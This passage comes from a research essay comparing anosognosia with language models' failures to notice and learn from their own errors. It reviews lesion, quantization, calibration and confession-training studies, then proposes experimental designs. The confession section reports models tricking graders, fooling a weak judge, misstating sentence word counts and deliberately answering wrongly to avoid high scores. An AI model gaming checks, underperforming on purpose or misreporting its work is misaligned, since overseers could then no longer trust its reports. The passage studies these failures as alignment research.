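Only those registered errors can be evidence about belief updating. Suppose Gemma rejects one of its answers about European rivers and then estimates how well it will do on the next ten questions about them. If its estimate is as high as before, that would be early evidence of a case like the man who could manage his gloves at home. Kumaran and colleagues asked about one answer at a time and, like the other probe studies, did not ask for such an estimate. The evidence from these studies is therefore almost entirely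 about monitoring, which it shows often fails, and it leaves open what models do with the errors they notice.

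## Changing the model to see whether its self-report follows

A probe can show that a hidden state differs between right and wrong answers, but not what that difference does in the model. A more direct approach is to change the model and check whether its self-report changes too. Neurologists learn from strokes similarly, by comparing what a patient has lost with where the damage is. But they cannot choose the damage, and Pacella and colleagues had to estimate from scans which connections each stroke had cut. A researcher who damages a language model knows exactly what she changed and can compare the result with the undamaged version.

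### Damaged abilities and damaged monitoring

Several studies have damaged models to see which abilities they lose. *Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns* (2026) reports that controlled damage to a model that handles pictures and text reproduced the naming mistakes of people with aphasia, a language impairment that often follows a stroke. With particular kinds of damage, the model's errors matched the complete error profiles of individual patients.

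In *Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order*, Wang and Bagci (2026) damaged eight models in seven ways, such as adding noise to the weights or deleting some of them, and tested 16 abilities with short questions. Within a model, four kinds of random damage removed the abilities in nearly the same order, with a median correlation of 0.90. The models lost facts with rare answers before facts with common ones, and could still pick the right answer from a list after they could no longer write it. Patients with semantic dementia, a disease that erodes knowledge of what words and things mean, lose it in a similar order.

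In a study of self-assessment, this order would let researchers predict which claims of ability the damage will make false. A damaged model should rate itself lower on the capitals of little-known countries and about the same on those of famous ones. But the damage may also make the errors harder for the model to notice. When a damaged model named the wrong capital, it usually chose one that is more common in text than the right one, and a familiar wrong answer may look correct when the model rereads it.

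Damage may make a model claim too little. In *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026), damage to Llama-2 cut its accuracy on world-history questions from about 70% to between 20% and 27%, roughly what guessing would give. One damaged model denied knowing the story of Cinderella, and the researchers did not count its answer. We can't tell from that one answer whether the model accurately reported what it had lost or gave another wrong answer because of the damage.

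*Can We Test Consciousness Theories on AI?* (2025) instead describes damage to the monitor, in an artificial system whose confidence ratings depend on a component called the Self-Model. Without this component, the system's accuracy barely changed, from 88.5% to 88.2%, but it stated a confidence of about 0.54 whether it was right or wrong, so it was now claiming too little. A monitoring failure therefore leads to overclaiming only if the system falls back on a claim that is too high. A patient falls back on the belief he held before the stroke, and a language model may fall back on a habit of sounding confident.

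### Models that did not report their own compression

The experiment closest to anosognosia is in *Anosognosia in LLMs*, by Izawa, Minegishi and Yamakata of the University of Tokyo. They quantized four open models, with between 8 and 32 billion weights, from 16 bits to 8 and to 4. Quantization saves memory by storing the weights at lower precision. A 16-bit weight can take 65,536 values, an 8-bit weight 256 and a 4-bit weight 16. They used one method that rounds each weight to the nearest available value and two others, GPTQ and AWQ, that use sample text to decide how to compress the weights.

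They then asked each version whether it had been modified, whether it was quantized, and whether its weights had 16, 8 or 4 bits, wording each question in 240 ways. The 8-bit versions answered much as the originals did. Some 4-bit versions answered differently, and Qwen3-8B reported quantization more often, but Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-32B hardly changed. The answers also varied widely between quantization methods. Izawa and colleagues think the changes came from a general loss of ability, not from the models recognising that they had been quantized.

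Showing each model one of its own answers before the questions did not help, and the text contained little information that could have helped. When the unquantized model read texts by all three versions, a probe on its hidden states identified which version wrote a text just under 40% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing.

The three versions had very different hidden states. The researchers gave them identical prompts and trained a probe to tell which version a hidden state came from. The probe was at chance on the first layer, which the researchers had not quantized, and almost perfect right after the first quantized layer. Its accuracy stayed above 80% in the last layers.

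They then tried to teach the models to report the difference. They trained a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights added to a model whose original weights stay fixed, and attached the same adapter to the 16-bit version and to the 8-bit and 4-bit versions made with GPTQ. The prompts were the same for every version, so the right answer could only be found from the model's internal states. On new wordings of the question, accuracy passed 90% within 600 training steps and later reached 100%. As a control, they attached an adapter to three identical 16-bit copies. It never did better than chance, so the first adapter must have used something inside the quantized models.

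But the adapter had learned very little about quantization in general. When the researchers attached it to 8-bit models compressed with AWQ or simple rounding, the models all answered "16-bit". Accuracy also collapsed when they kept GPTQ but changed how many weights it processed as a group. Training an adapter on both GPTQ and AWQ did not solve the problem. The models also did not learn to recognise that something was wrong with them. After training, both the quantized and unquantized versions described themselves as abnormal more often.

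### A trace without a reference

Izawa and colleagues conclude that the models have the signal but lack the circuitry to read it out. They think this differs from the human disorder because a stroke damages monitoring that once worked, while the models probably never developed any.

The probe result doesn't show that the signal was available to the model itself. Suppose a man's watch runs five minutes slow. A jeweller can find the error by comparing the hands with an accurate clock, but the man has only the watch, so he cannot find it by looking more carefully.

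Suppose that one number in the hidden state averages 2.0 in the original model and 2.6 in the 4-bit version. A probe trained on labelled examples of both can place its threshold at 2.3 and almost always identify the version correctly. The 4-bit model itself has only ever had the 2.6 average. Unless it also stores the 2.0 somewhere, it has a trace of the compression but no mismatch signal, because a mismatch requires two values.

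The adapter let a single model report its own precision with no other version present, but it still had a reference in its weights, because it had seen labelled examples of all three versions during training. Its mistakes also suggest that it had learned to recognise particular kinds of compression. A detector that compared the current state with a stored normal state should have labelled an unfamiliar compressed model "not 16-bit". This one answered "16-bit", as though it recognised nothing and gave the default answer. That is not conclusive, because 8-bit compression changes a model so little that its states may have been closer to those of the original than to anything else the adapter had seen.

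Another reply is that the later layers of a model learned to work with what the earlier layers produced before compression, so they might contain an implicit reference. This is possible, but it would count as monitoring only if the later layers used the difference between that reference and what they now receive, and the models' answers gave no sign that they did.

Experiments with text also suggest that a comparison is necessary. The researchers trained the unquantized model to identify which version had written a text. Its accuracy rose only from 33% to about 38% when it saw one text at a time, but it picked out the 4-bit version's text more than 85% of the time when it saw texts from all three versions side by side.

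The missing reference also explains why Lindsey's model could react to a change in its state when the quantized models could not. In his experiment with the word "bread", the model could compare the word in its answer with its own state from earlier in the same conversation. Compression affects a model from the first word, so a quantized model has no earlier uncompressed state to compare with. Izawa and colleagues suggest that models could memorise what their uncompressed state looks like and report departures from it. If models need such a memory to report compression, they are missing a reference as well as the readout.

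By the definition used for patients, this is still a monitoring failure, because the model has no usable mismatch signal. But patients do have a reference to compare against. On Frith's and Berti's accounts, the motor system predicts the movement of the paralysed arm, and the patient also remembers an arm that worked. The puzzle is why neither the prediction nor the memory leads him to notice the paralysis.

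### Whether the models had anything to deny

A stroke patient who denies his paralysis is wrong about what he can do, but many of the quantized models had lost almost no ability. Compressing to 8 bits changed the scores of three of the four models on a difficult general-knowledge test by 0.2 points or less, averaged over the methods. If one of these models had said "I can answer questions as well as before", it would have been right.

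The questions were also about the model's weights, not its abilities. A doctor testing for anosognosia asks the patient to raise his arm, and doesn't expect him to feel that his premotor cortex is damaged. A model that answers "16-bit" when its weights have 8 bits is wrong about how it was built, which is very different from a patient claiming he can move a paralysed limb.

The denials are more interesting when they come from compressed models that were badly impaired. Simple rounding to 4 bits lowered Qwen3-32B's score from 69 to 26, yet the model's reports of quantization hardly changed on average across the 4-bit methods. That average includes methods that lowered its score by only one to three points, so it may hide a larger change in the worst case. The researchers did not ask the models to rate themselves on a task before and after attempting it, so the experiment cannot show whether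 an impaired model would have noticed its failures or learned from them.

### Training a model to predict its own accuracy

Training a model to give better self-reports is another way of changing it. If its reports improve, there are at least three possible reasons. The model may have learned to report a signal it already had, it may have learned a new signal, or the old training may have rewarded overclaiming and the new training does not.

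Yax, Palminteri and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, separated the first two possibilities better than most studies. They trained ten open models to predict, before answering a multiple-choice question, how likely they were to get it right. Before training, the models' stated confidence had almost no relation to their accuracy (a correlation of 0.04). After training, the correlation was 0.73 on topics left out of training. The researchers read the new predictions from an added output rather than the models' words, so part of the gain could come from the change in method.

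On questions similar to the training set, the trained models' confidence followed their accuracy. On more distant questions, it followed consistency, meaning how strongly the model favoured one option over the others, whether or not that option was right. For example, a model that gives one of four options a probability of 97% and each of the others 1% has a consistency of about 0.88 on the researchers' scale, where 0 means that all the options are equally likely and 1 means that the model always gives the same answer. If the favoured option is wrong, the model has a 1% chance of answering correctly, but after training it will still say that it is likely to succeed.

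Consistency is a property of a model's own answers, so it existed before training. The models learned to track it early in training, and the skill carried over to other subjects. They learned to track accuracy later, and only on questions similar to the training questions, which suggests that they had learned which of those kinds of question they tend to get wrong. So training gave them access to an existing signal and taught them a new one, but neither would reveal the errors that most resemble anosognosia, which are those a model makes confidently every time.

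Better calibration does not always mean better self-knowledge. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) points out that mathematically rescaling a model's confidence improves calibration without changing the model.

### Rewarding accurate self-judgment

In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026), Liu, Caciularu and colleagues at Yale and Google Research used reinforcement learning to train a model that gave a confidence score with each sentence. In reinforcement learning, a model produces several answers and training makes the better-scoring ones more likely. The researchers sampled several answers to the same question and took the agreement between them as the model's real confidence. The main reward was for stating a confidence close to that figure, with smaller rewards for other things, including correct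 answers.

They added a second judgment. The model also had to predict what share of its confidence scores would turn out to match. If an answer already scored above average on matching, the training multiplied its advantage by

1 + Z, where Z = 1 − (predicted share − actual share)²

Suppose three out of four scores match, so the actual share is 0.75, and the answer's advantage over the average is 0.2. If the model predicted 0.75, Z is 1 and the advantage doubles to 0.4. If it predicted 0.25, Z is 1 − 0.5² = 0.75 and the advantage becomes 0.35. The bonus for predicting its share accurately is fairly small, and answers with below-average matching do not get it.

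The researchers trained the models on 2,000 trivia questions and tested them on ten datasets, including mathematics. A score of 1 means that stated confidence matches consistency perfectly.

| Model | Before training | Ordinary reinforcement learning | With the self-judgment bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.84 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.83 |

The headline 63% gain is for Qwen3-8B and is measured against ordinary reinforcement learning, which did not work for that model. For Llama, the gain was about 9%. Still, both methods used the same main reward, so a change in what training rewards cannot by itself explain why only one of them worked for Qwen.

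The models most likely learned to report a signal they already had. They were trained for consistency, which Yax and colleagues found that models learn easily and apply to new subjects, and here too the skill carried over from trivia to mathematics. GPT-5, a far more capable model, scored only 0.61 even with a prompt designed to help, so a lack of general ability does not seem to have been the problem. But training also changed the answers, and Llama's accuracy rose from 31% to 41%, so some of the better match may have come from answers that moved towards the stated confidence.

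The main reward measured whether the model's stated confidence matched how often it gave an answer, not whether the answer was correct, so it was not an error signal. A model that says nine times out of ten that Sydney is the capital of Australia, and states 90% confidence, would get the full reward. So would a patient who always claims to have raised his arm and is always sure of it. Only the smaller rewards for correct answers work against such errors.

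### Training a model to confess

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes training a version of GPT-5 Thinking to follow each answer with a report called a confession. The confession listed the instructions the model should have followed and whether it had followed each one. A separate reward depended only on the confession's honesty, and admitting a fault in the confession never reduced the reward for the main answer.

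*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains why training a model to confess might work. Suppose a programming task is so hard that an honest solution has a 10% chance of passing the tests, while a trick has a 50% chance of fooling the grader. Training then favours the trick. In the confession, the model can easily describe the trick, and the evidence is easy to check. If an honest description convinces the judge scoring the confession more than half the time, and a false denial only half the time, training favours an honest confession.

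One task was to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, although the real counts were different. In its private reasoning, it had already noted that the counts might not be exact, and in the confession it said it had not followed the instruction. The model had this information before the confession, but by the time it confessed it no longer had a reason to leave it out.

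OpenAI also trained a model using a judge that was easy to fool. The model's main answers fooled the judge more often, but its confessions became more accurate, until they reported nearly all of its failures.

Averaged over tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, the model broke its instructions without confessing in 4.4% of cases. Taken literally, OpenAI's definition makes this a share of all responses, so it depends on how often the model misbehaved. If the model broke its instructions in 20% of responses, for example, it did not confess to about a fifth of those failures (4.4 out of 20).

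According to OpenAI, nearly all the missed confessions occurred when the instructions were ambiguous or the model had not realised its mistake. Confession training therefore seems to help mainly when a model assesses its work accurately but does not report the assessment, a case that neither explanation of anosognosia covers. It does much less for monitoring failure, because an agent that never compared the new database with the old one does not know of any mistake to confess.

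Barak and colleagues compared confessions before and after a newer version of the training. When the model had done nothing wrong, its confessions changed little, so the training had not simply taught it to admit to everything, unlike the adapter that made even the unquantized model call itself abnormal. When the model had misbehaved, training made it more likely to state plainly that it had failed an objective and less likely to say it was unsure. Untrained confessions already mentioned some of the misbehaviour, which again suggests that the model had some of the information before training. Confessions got worse in one test, where the model deliberately gave wrong answers to avoid scoring too high, mostly because it admitted the wrong answers but not the reason for them.

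It is still possible that training taught the model what to look for when it rereads its answer and reasoning, which any other reader could do too. Barak and colleagues proposed checking whether a model confesses more accurately about its own work than about another model's, but had not yet done so. If there were no difference, training would have taught the model to be a good reviewer, and its confessions would not be evidence of a private error signal.

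Other results favour a general willingness to disclose as the explanation. *Split Personality Training* (2026) cites a study in which researchers trained models to admit factual mistakes, and the models also became more willing to admit hidden objectives. Factual questions could not have taught the models what those objectives were, so the training must have affected whether they reported them. The paper also warns that confession training changes the weights a model uses for its ordinary work. It instead puts the honest reporter in an adapter that is switched off while the model works, so better reports can't result from different behaviour.

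A confession is a retrospective estimate in words, because it concerns the answer the model has just given. The reward does not depend on what the model says about its chances at the next task, so a model could confess every time it writes a letter with the wrong number of words and still say that the next letter will have exactly the right number.

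## Experiments that could tell the explanations apart

To tell a monitoring failure from a belief-updating failure, researchers need to measure both how a model judges its own attempt and what it then believes about its ability, on the same tasks. Five designs built from published methods would do this. Several groups have already run large parts of them on language models, usually to answer a different question.

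### Three estimates and no feedback

The simplest design copies the bedside task of Kirsch and colleagues, in which stroke patients rated an ability, tried the action, rated the attempt and rated the ability again. A researcher chooses a pool of programming tasks of which the model solved 40% in separate runs. She describes the pool, shows a few examples, and asks the model what percentage of 50 such tasks it would solve. The model attempts 50 tasks without receiving any results, rates each solution, and estimates what percentage it solved. It then estimates its success on 50 new tasks from the same pool. Because the opening question is about the pool rather than particular tasks, a reasoning model cannot solve the tasks privately before it answers.

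Suppose three invented models each solve 20 of the 50 tasks and give these estimates, in per cent:

| Model | Prior | Retrospective | Posterior | Update weight | Suggests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M | 80 | 78 | 79 | 0.50, but meaningless | Monitoring failure |
| U | 80 | 42 | 76 | 0.11 | Updating failure |
| S | 80 | 42 | 46 | 0.89 | Sound updating |

Model M barely detected that anything had gone wrong. Model U did detect it, since its estimate of 42% is almost exactly right, but it closed only 4 points of a 38-point gap (4/38 = 0.11). Model S closed 34 of the 38 points (0.89). It also overclaimed at first, but it corrected the claim once it had evidence, so neither explanation applies to it.

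Model M's weight of 0.50 comes from dividing one point by two. If its posterior estimate had been 78, the weight would be 1, and if it had been 80, the weight would be 0, although a one-point difference is meaningless. For Model U, a one-point change alters the weight by less than 0.03. Researchers should therefore calculate a weight only if the first two estimates differ by a minimum set beforehand, perhaps ten points, and otherwise record the model's updating as unknown.

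A low retrospective estimate would count against a monitoring failure if the model's ratings of individual solutions also identify the failed ones. Without that check, the estimate may have fallen only because the model became more cautious in general, as Claude Haiku did in a trivia game. A posterior estimate that stays low would count against an updating failure.

The number of tasks matters because one failure is weak evidence. If a model's starting belief counts as much as evidence from ten tasks, the correct weight on new results is 1/11, or 0.09, after one task and 50/60, or 0.83, after 50. Model U's weight of 0.11 would be about right after one task, but after 50 it would be right only if the model's starting belief counted as much as evidence from 425 tasks. Researchers could use batches of 1, 5 and 50 tasks and check whether the weight rises roughly as it should, from 0.09 to 0.33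 to 0.83.

Short batches would also expose the opposite fault, giving new evidence too much weight. *AutoDiscovery* (2025), a method for automated scientific discovery, includes a test in which a language model with a strong belief in a hypothesis saw new experimental evidence. Its belief dropped to 0.51, although combining the old belief with the evidence would have given 0.74. A model that discards its starting belief like this would look much like Model S after 50 tasks, but it would overreact to a single failure.

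Another confound is anchoring. The number 80 is still in the conversation when the model gives its posterior estimate, and Model U may be moving back toward it. Researchers can remove a model's earlier answer, which they cannot do with a patient. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, asked Gemma 3 12B to choose twice between two latitudes for a city. When the model could see its first answer, its confidence in that answer was 21 percentage points higher than an ideal reasoner's. When the researchers replaced the answer with "xx", the model's confidence was almost exactly right.

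In the three-estimate design, the researcher would make two copies of the conversation after the 50 attempts and delete the prior estimate from one. If Model U estimates 76 in the copy that keeps the prior estimate of 80, and 50 in the other, most of its apparent updating failure is anchoring.

Asking the ability question a second time can also hint that the answer should change. In the patient task, the last question began "Now that you've tried this", which might have suggested this. Some copies of the model should answer the question twice with no attempt in between, to show how much repeating it changes the estimate.

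The tasks must also be hard enough for the model to overclaim. In *LADDER*, Yin, Liang and colleagues (2026) asked 18 models to estimate their accuracy in 20 subjects of a multiple-choice knowledge test. Eleven underestimated themselves on average, including GPT-5.5 and all three Claude models, which answered more than 90% of the questions correctly. A model whose first estimate is too low has no overclaim to correct, just as the aware patients in the bedside task had no high ratings to lower.

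Models U and S differ only in the posterior estimate. Neither the games that Cash and colleagues used nor the software repairs of Barkan and colleagues included that estimate, so the two models would have looked identical in both.

### Marks from a checker of known reliability

Model M might update correctly if it had information about its failures. To test this, the researcher can show it a pass or fail mark for each of its 50 solutions, state how often the checker is right, and ask for the posterior estimate again.

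A checker that is right 90% of the time would pass 18 of the 20 correct solutions and 3 of the 30 wrong ones, so the model would see 21 passes. A 70% checker would give 23 passes, and a 50% checker would give 25 regardless of how many solutions were correct. Suppose an ideal reasoner initially estimated its success rate at 80% and gave that estimate as much weight as ten tasks of evidence. Its estimate would fall to about 50% with the 90% checker and about 64% with the 70% checker, and would stay at 80% with the 50% checker.

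If Model M has only a monitoring failure, its estimate should fall from 79% to about 50% with the 90% checker. If the estimate barely moves, the model has an updating failure as well, which the three estimates could not show. Model U's estimate should change little, because the model had already registered most of its failures. If the estimate falls to 50% instead, Model U can revise its view of its ability when the evidence comes from outside. Its earlier estimate of 76% may then have reflected a reasonable distrust of its own judgement, and the case for an updating failure is much weaker.

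The main confound is that a model may simply agree with the user, lowering its estimate because someone told it that it failed, whether or not the source is reliable. The checker that guesses controls for this, because its marks contain no information and should not change the estimate.

Language models may have trouble updating their confidence correctly. After Gemma had chosen a latitude, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues told it what another, fictitious model had answered and how accurate that model was, from 50% to 100%. When Gemma could not see its first answer, opposing advice from a model said to be right half the time made it switch more than half the time, unless its initial confidence was above about 77%. Across all levels of accuracy, opposing advice moved Gemma's confidence 2.58 times as far as Bayes' theorem requires, while supporting advice moved it 1.1 times as far.

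A fall in Model M's estimate is therefore not enough to show sound updating. The researcher has to compare the size of the fall with the ideal at each level of reliability, and include batches in which the marks are better than the model expected. *BASIL* (2025) applies a similar standard to sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. It compares how much a model's probability estimates change after new evidence with the change Bayes' theorem prescribes, so a justified change of mind need not count as sycophancy.

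Model U may also be slow to revise any belief, not just beliefs about itself. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) found that language models generally violate Bayes' rule when revising beliefs within a conversation, but do far better when they can reason first and run code. A control task should present the same 50 marks as, for example, a factory inspector's results, and ask about the next 50 products. The model must have the same tools in both tasks, or the effect of different tools could be mistaken for a special resistance to bad news about itself.

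*Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* measures the correlation between the updates a model should make and those it does make. A model that always updated half as much as it should would have a perfect correlation, so researchers making this comparison also need to measure the size of the updates.

Yin and colleagues ran a similar experiment but did not tell the models how reliable the feedback was. In each session, a model answered 50 questions, and a simulated user confirmed the answers, corrected them or left their correctness unclear. The model then read the history and estimated its accuracy in each subject. For 15 of the 18 models, these estimates were less accurate than those the model gave without the history. But each session had only two or three questions per subject, so the measured accuracy used to judge the estimates was noisy.

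In a separate test, three models read feedback on 398 questions. When all the marks were accurate, GPT-5.5's estimates were off by about 1 percentage point per subject. When 30% of the marks were wrong, they were off by about 28 points. If the model had answered 93% of these questions correctly, as it did in the main test, the faulty marks would have put its score at 67%, which is 26 points too low. GPT-5.5 seems to have taken the marks roughly at face value. Telling it how reliable the marks are would show whether it can allow for errors it knows about.

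### The same transcript under two names

Some patients who denied their own disability could see that someone else in their state would have difficulty walking. To look for a similar split in a model, a researcher can put the same transcript of 50 attempts in the user's message to two copies, telling one that the work is its own and the other that it is a different model's. She then asks each copy how many tasks the author solved and how many of the next 50 the author would solve.

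If Model M has a monitoring failure that affects only its own work, it should estimate about 78% under its own name and about 42% under the other name. If it can't recognise these errors in anyone's work, it will estimate 78% under both. Model U should estimate 42% under both names but forecast 76% for itself and perhaps 46% for the other model. A forecast of 76% for both would mean that Model U updates too little in general, whether or not the beliefs are about itself. The updating explanation would also be weaker if the ratings of the attempt already differed between the names, before there was anything to update.

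In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) placed the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished answer, and tested whether 14 open models still reached the right answer. He defined the blind spot as the fraction by which a model's success rate falls when the error is its own rather than the user's. A model that recovers from 80% of the user's errors and 28% of its own has a blind spot of 1 − 0.28/0.80, or 65%. The average in his test was 64.5%. Adding the word "Wait" after the error shrank the blind spot by 89.3%, so the models had the knowledge to correct these errors but usually did not use it.

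This experiment doesn't separate the effects of authorship and position in the conversation. A model that sees an error in its own answer is in the middle of writing, while a model that sees one in the user's message is starting a reply. Tsui acknowledges this and limits his claims to the role in the conversation. The proposed design would change only the named author.

He also planted most of the errors, to make sure the models could correct them. When he took errors that models had made and left uncorrected, and presented them as the user's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. Many natural errors may therefore go unnoticed, whether they are presented as the user's or the model's, because the model doesn't know the right answer.

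The name might also raise every rating by the same amount. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) compared what 12 models predicted about their own behaviour with what they predicted for capable AI agents in general. The models predicted rates of harmful behaviour 15 percentage points lower for themselves. If a model adds 15 points to its rating of every solution that carries its own name, its estimate rises from 42% to 57%, but it still separates right solutions from wrong ones as well as before. A monitoring failure should lower the AUROC of the ratings, so researchers should report both the average rating and the AUROC.

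A model may also overrate its own work because it would make the same mistakes again, even if it doesn't know who wrote the work. To separate this cause from the effect of believing the work is its own, researchers need transcripts from the model and from another model, with each transcript shown under both names. The transcripts must also contain visible evidence of failure, such as a program that plainly can't run. The answers in *Anosognosia in LLMs* lacked such evidence.

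### Changing the error signal

If researchers can find a signal inside the model that marks a solution as wrong, they can alter the signal without changing the solution. The model rereads its 50 solutions, with the signal made stronger or weaker at the end of some of them, and then gives its retrospective and posterior estimates.

If the researcher strengthens the signal on ten of the 20 correct solutions, a model that uses the signal should believe that it solved ten fewer and lower its ratings of only those ten. Model U's retrospective estimate would fall from 42% to 22%, but its posterior estimate would stay near 76%. Model S's retrospective estimate would fall by the same amount, and with the same weight of 0.89, its posterior estimate would fall from 46% to about 28%.

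For Model M, she would strengthen the signal on the 30 failed solutions. If the signal was too weak to affect the model's report, the retrospective estimate should fall from 78% towards 40%, and the posterior estimate should fall too. If only the retrospective estimate falls, the model also has an updating failure. If neither falls, a probe may be able to read the signal even though the model doesn't use it to assess itself, and this test cannot decide between the explanations. For Model U, if strengthening the signal lowered the posterior estimate, that would count against an updating failure.

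Kumaran and colleagues have shown that the first half of this design is feasible. By restoring the hidden state at a line break, they changed whether Gemma 3 27B accepted its own answers, and they found the same pattern in Qwen 2.5 7B. The direction in the hidden states that tracks the model's verdict on an answer was almost perpendicular to the one that tracks whether it knows the answer (cosine 0.007), so researchers may be able to change the verdict without changing the model's apparent knowledge. To complete the design, researchers would have to ask the model how well it expects to do on the next questions.

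A strong enough intervention can lower a model's confidence in everything, or break the model. Blending whole hidden states ruined the reasoning of Yuan and colleagues' smaller model, but removing half of the error direction left its accuracy unchanged at 65%, so editing a single direction is safer than blending whole states. As controls, researchers should apply an equally large change in a random direction and ask the model to rate an unrelated ability, such as naming capital cities. If the intervention lowers that rating too, it has reduced the model's confidence in general.

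Tsui found another candidate for this kind of test in two families of small models. He calculated the average difference between the models' hidden states when an error was in their own answer and when the same error was in the user's message. Steering along that direction made the models correct their own errors. Researchers could combine this with the two-name design by keeping the name the same and changing only the internal signal. All these experiments need access to the model's hidden states, so outside researchers can run them only on open models.

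### A new conversation, with and without the record

In the final design, the researcher opens a new conversation and asks the model what percentage of 50 such tasks it would solve. Some copies of the model receive no record of the earlier attempts, some receive the transcript without marks, and some receive the transcript with correct marks.

Without a record, all three models, including Model S, should return to estimates of about 80%, so a high estimate in that condition is not evidence of an updating failure. With the unmarked transcript, Model S should fall to about 46%, while Models M and U should stay high, M because it doesn't detect the failures and U because it discounts them. With the marked transcript, Model M should fall to about 47% if its only fault is in monitoring, and Model U should stay near 76%.

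If Model M's estimate falls after it reads the unmarked transcript, the model could recognise the failures all along, and perhaps did not check while working. That would still be a monitoring failure, but a second reading can repair it. If Model U's estimate falls in the new conversation, its earlier rebound depended on something in the old one, such as the number 80 or a tendency to be consistent, rather than on a resistant belief.

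The marked record must not contain the answer to the question the model is asked. When Yin and colleagues gave 18 models their own accuracy in each subject and asked them to report it, all of them repeated the figures exactly. This shows that a model can read a number, but does not show that it has revised a belief. The researcher should list the 50 results without a total, then either ask the model about new tasks or offer it a contract that costs it money if it fails.

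A model may also forecast poorly after reading the record for reasons unrelated to how it judges itself. In *BayesBench*, larger models were better at inferring a hidden quantity from evidence, but they were not reliably better at predicting what would happen next. Some of the tasks may also be hard to forecast from any record. In one analysis, Yin and colleagues used a model's results on the first four questions in each subject to predict its results on the next four. These predictions were more accurate than one overall average in only two of six configurations.

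The best control is to give the same record to another model and ask it for the same forecast. Blandfort and Pawar did this for behaviour such as giving in to pushback or misusing a tool. Models' predictions of their own behaviour in other situations had a correlation of 0.19 with what they did when they had read their own record, and 0.04 when they had only a description of the situation. An outside model that read the same record reached 0.28, and models were no better at using their own record than another model's. If an outside model forecasts 46% from Model U's transcript and Model U forecasts 76%, the evidence was in the record and Model U did not use it.

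### Reading mixed results

Real models are unlikely to fit M, U or S exactly. Suppose a fourth model, X, gives estimates of 80, 60 and 72. It detected half of its excess, then added back more than half of that amount. We can estimate how much of its remaining overclaim comes from each fault if we again assume that its starting belief was worth ten tasks and so should have had a weight of 0.83.

With perfect monitoring and correct updating, the model would end at 80 − 0.83 × 40, or 46.7%, which is 6.7 points too high only because of where it started. With its actual retrospective estimate of 60 and correct updating, it would end at 63.3%, so faulty monitoring adds 16.7 points. Its actual posterior estimate of 72% is 8.7 points higher again, and faulty updating accounts for those. The same calculation for all four models gives:

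| Model | Estimates | Overclaim at the end | From the start | From monitoring | From updating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M | 80, 78, 79 | 39 | 6.7 | 31.7 | 0.7 |
| U | 80, 42, 76 | 36 | 6.7 | 1.7 | 27.7 |
| S | 80, 42, 46 | 6 | 6.7 | 1.7 | −2.3 |
| X | 80, 60, 72 | 32 | 6.7 | 16.7 | 8.7 |

Rounding accounts for the small differences in the totals. Model S's negative figure means it lowered its estimate slightly more than necessary. Model M had only two points to learn from, so its 0.7 does not show that it updates well, and researchers would need the marks to find out whether it does. The split also depends on the ten-task assumption, so researchers should repeat the calculation for a range of values.

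The decision table combines the five designs. "Low" means close to the true success rate, and "marks" means marks from the 90% checker.

| Three estimates | Posterior estimate after marks | Own name against another's | Error signal strengthened | New conversation with marked record | Most likely reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High, high, high | Low | Attempt rated higher under own name, or high under both | Both later estimates fall | Low | Monitoring failure |
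| High, low, high | High | Same rating of the attempt, higher forecast for itself | Only the retrospective estimate falls | High | Updating failure about itself |
| High, low, high | High | Same rating, same high forecast | Only the retrospective estimate falls | High | Slow updating in general; confirm with the factory task |
| High, low, high | Low | Varies | Varies | Low | Anchoring, or distrust of its own judgement |
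| High, high, high | High, though it accepts the marks | Attempt rated higher under own name, or high under both | Only the retrospective estimate falls | High | Both failures |
| High, middling, fairly high | Falls part of the way | Small differences | Both fall, the posterior estimate less | Falls part of the way | Partial forms of both; split the overclaim |
| High, low, low | Low | Same rating, same low forecast | Both fall | Low | Sound updating from a poor start |
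| Any | Falls as far when the checker guesses | Varies | Varies | Varies | Agreement with the user; the marks decide nothing |
| High, high, high | High, whatever the marks | No difference | No change | High | Stock phrase or very firm belief; see whether it varies with difficulty |
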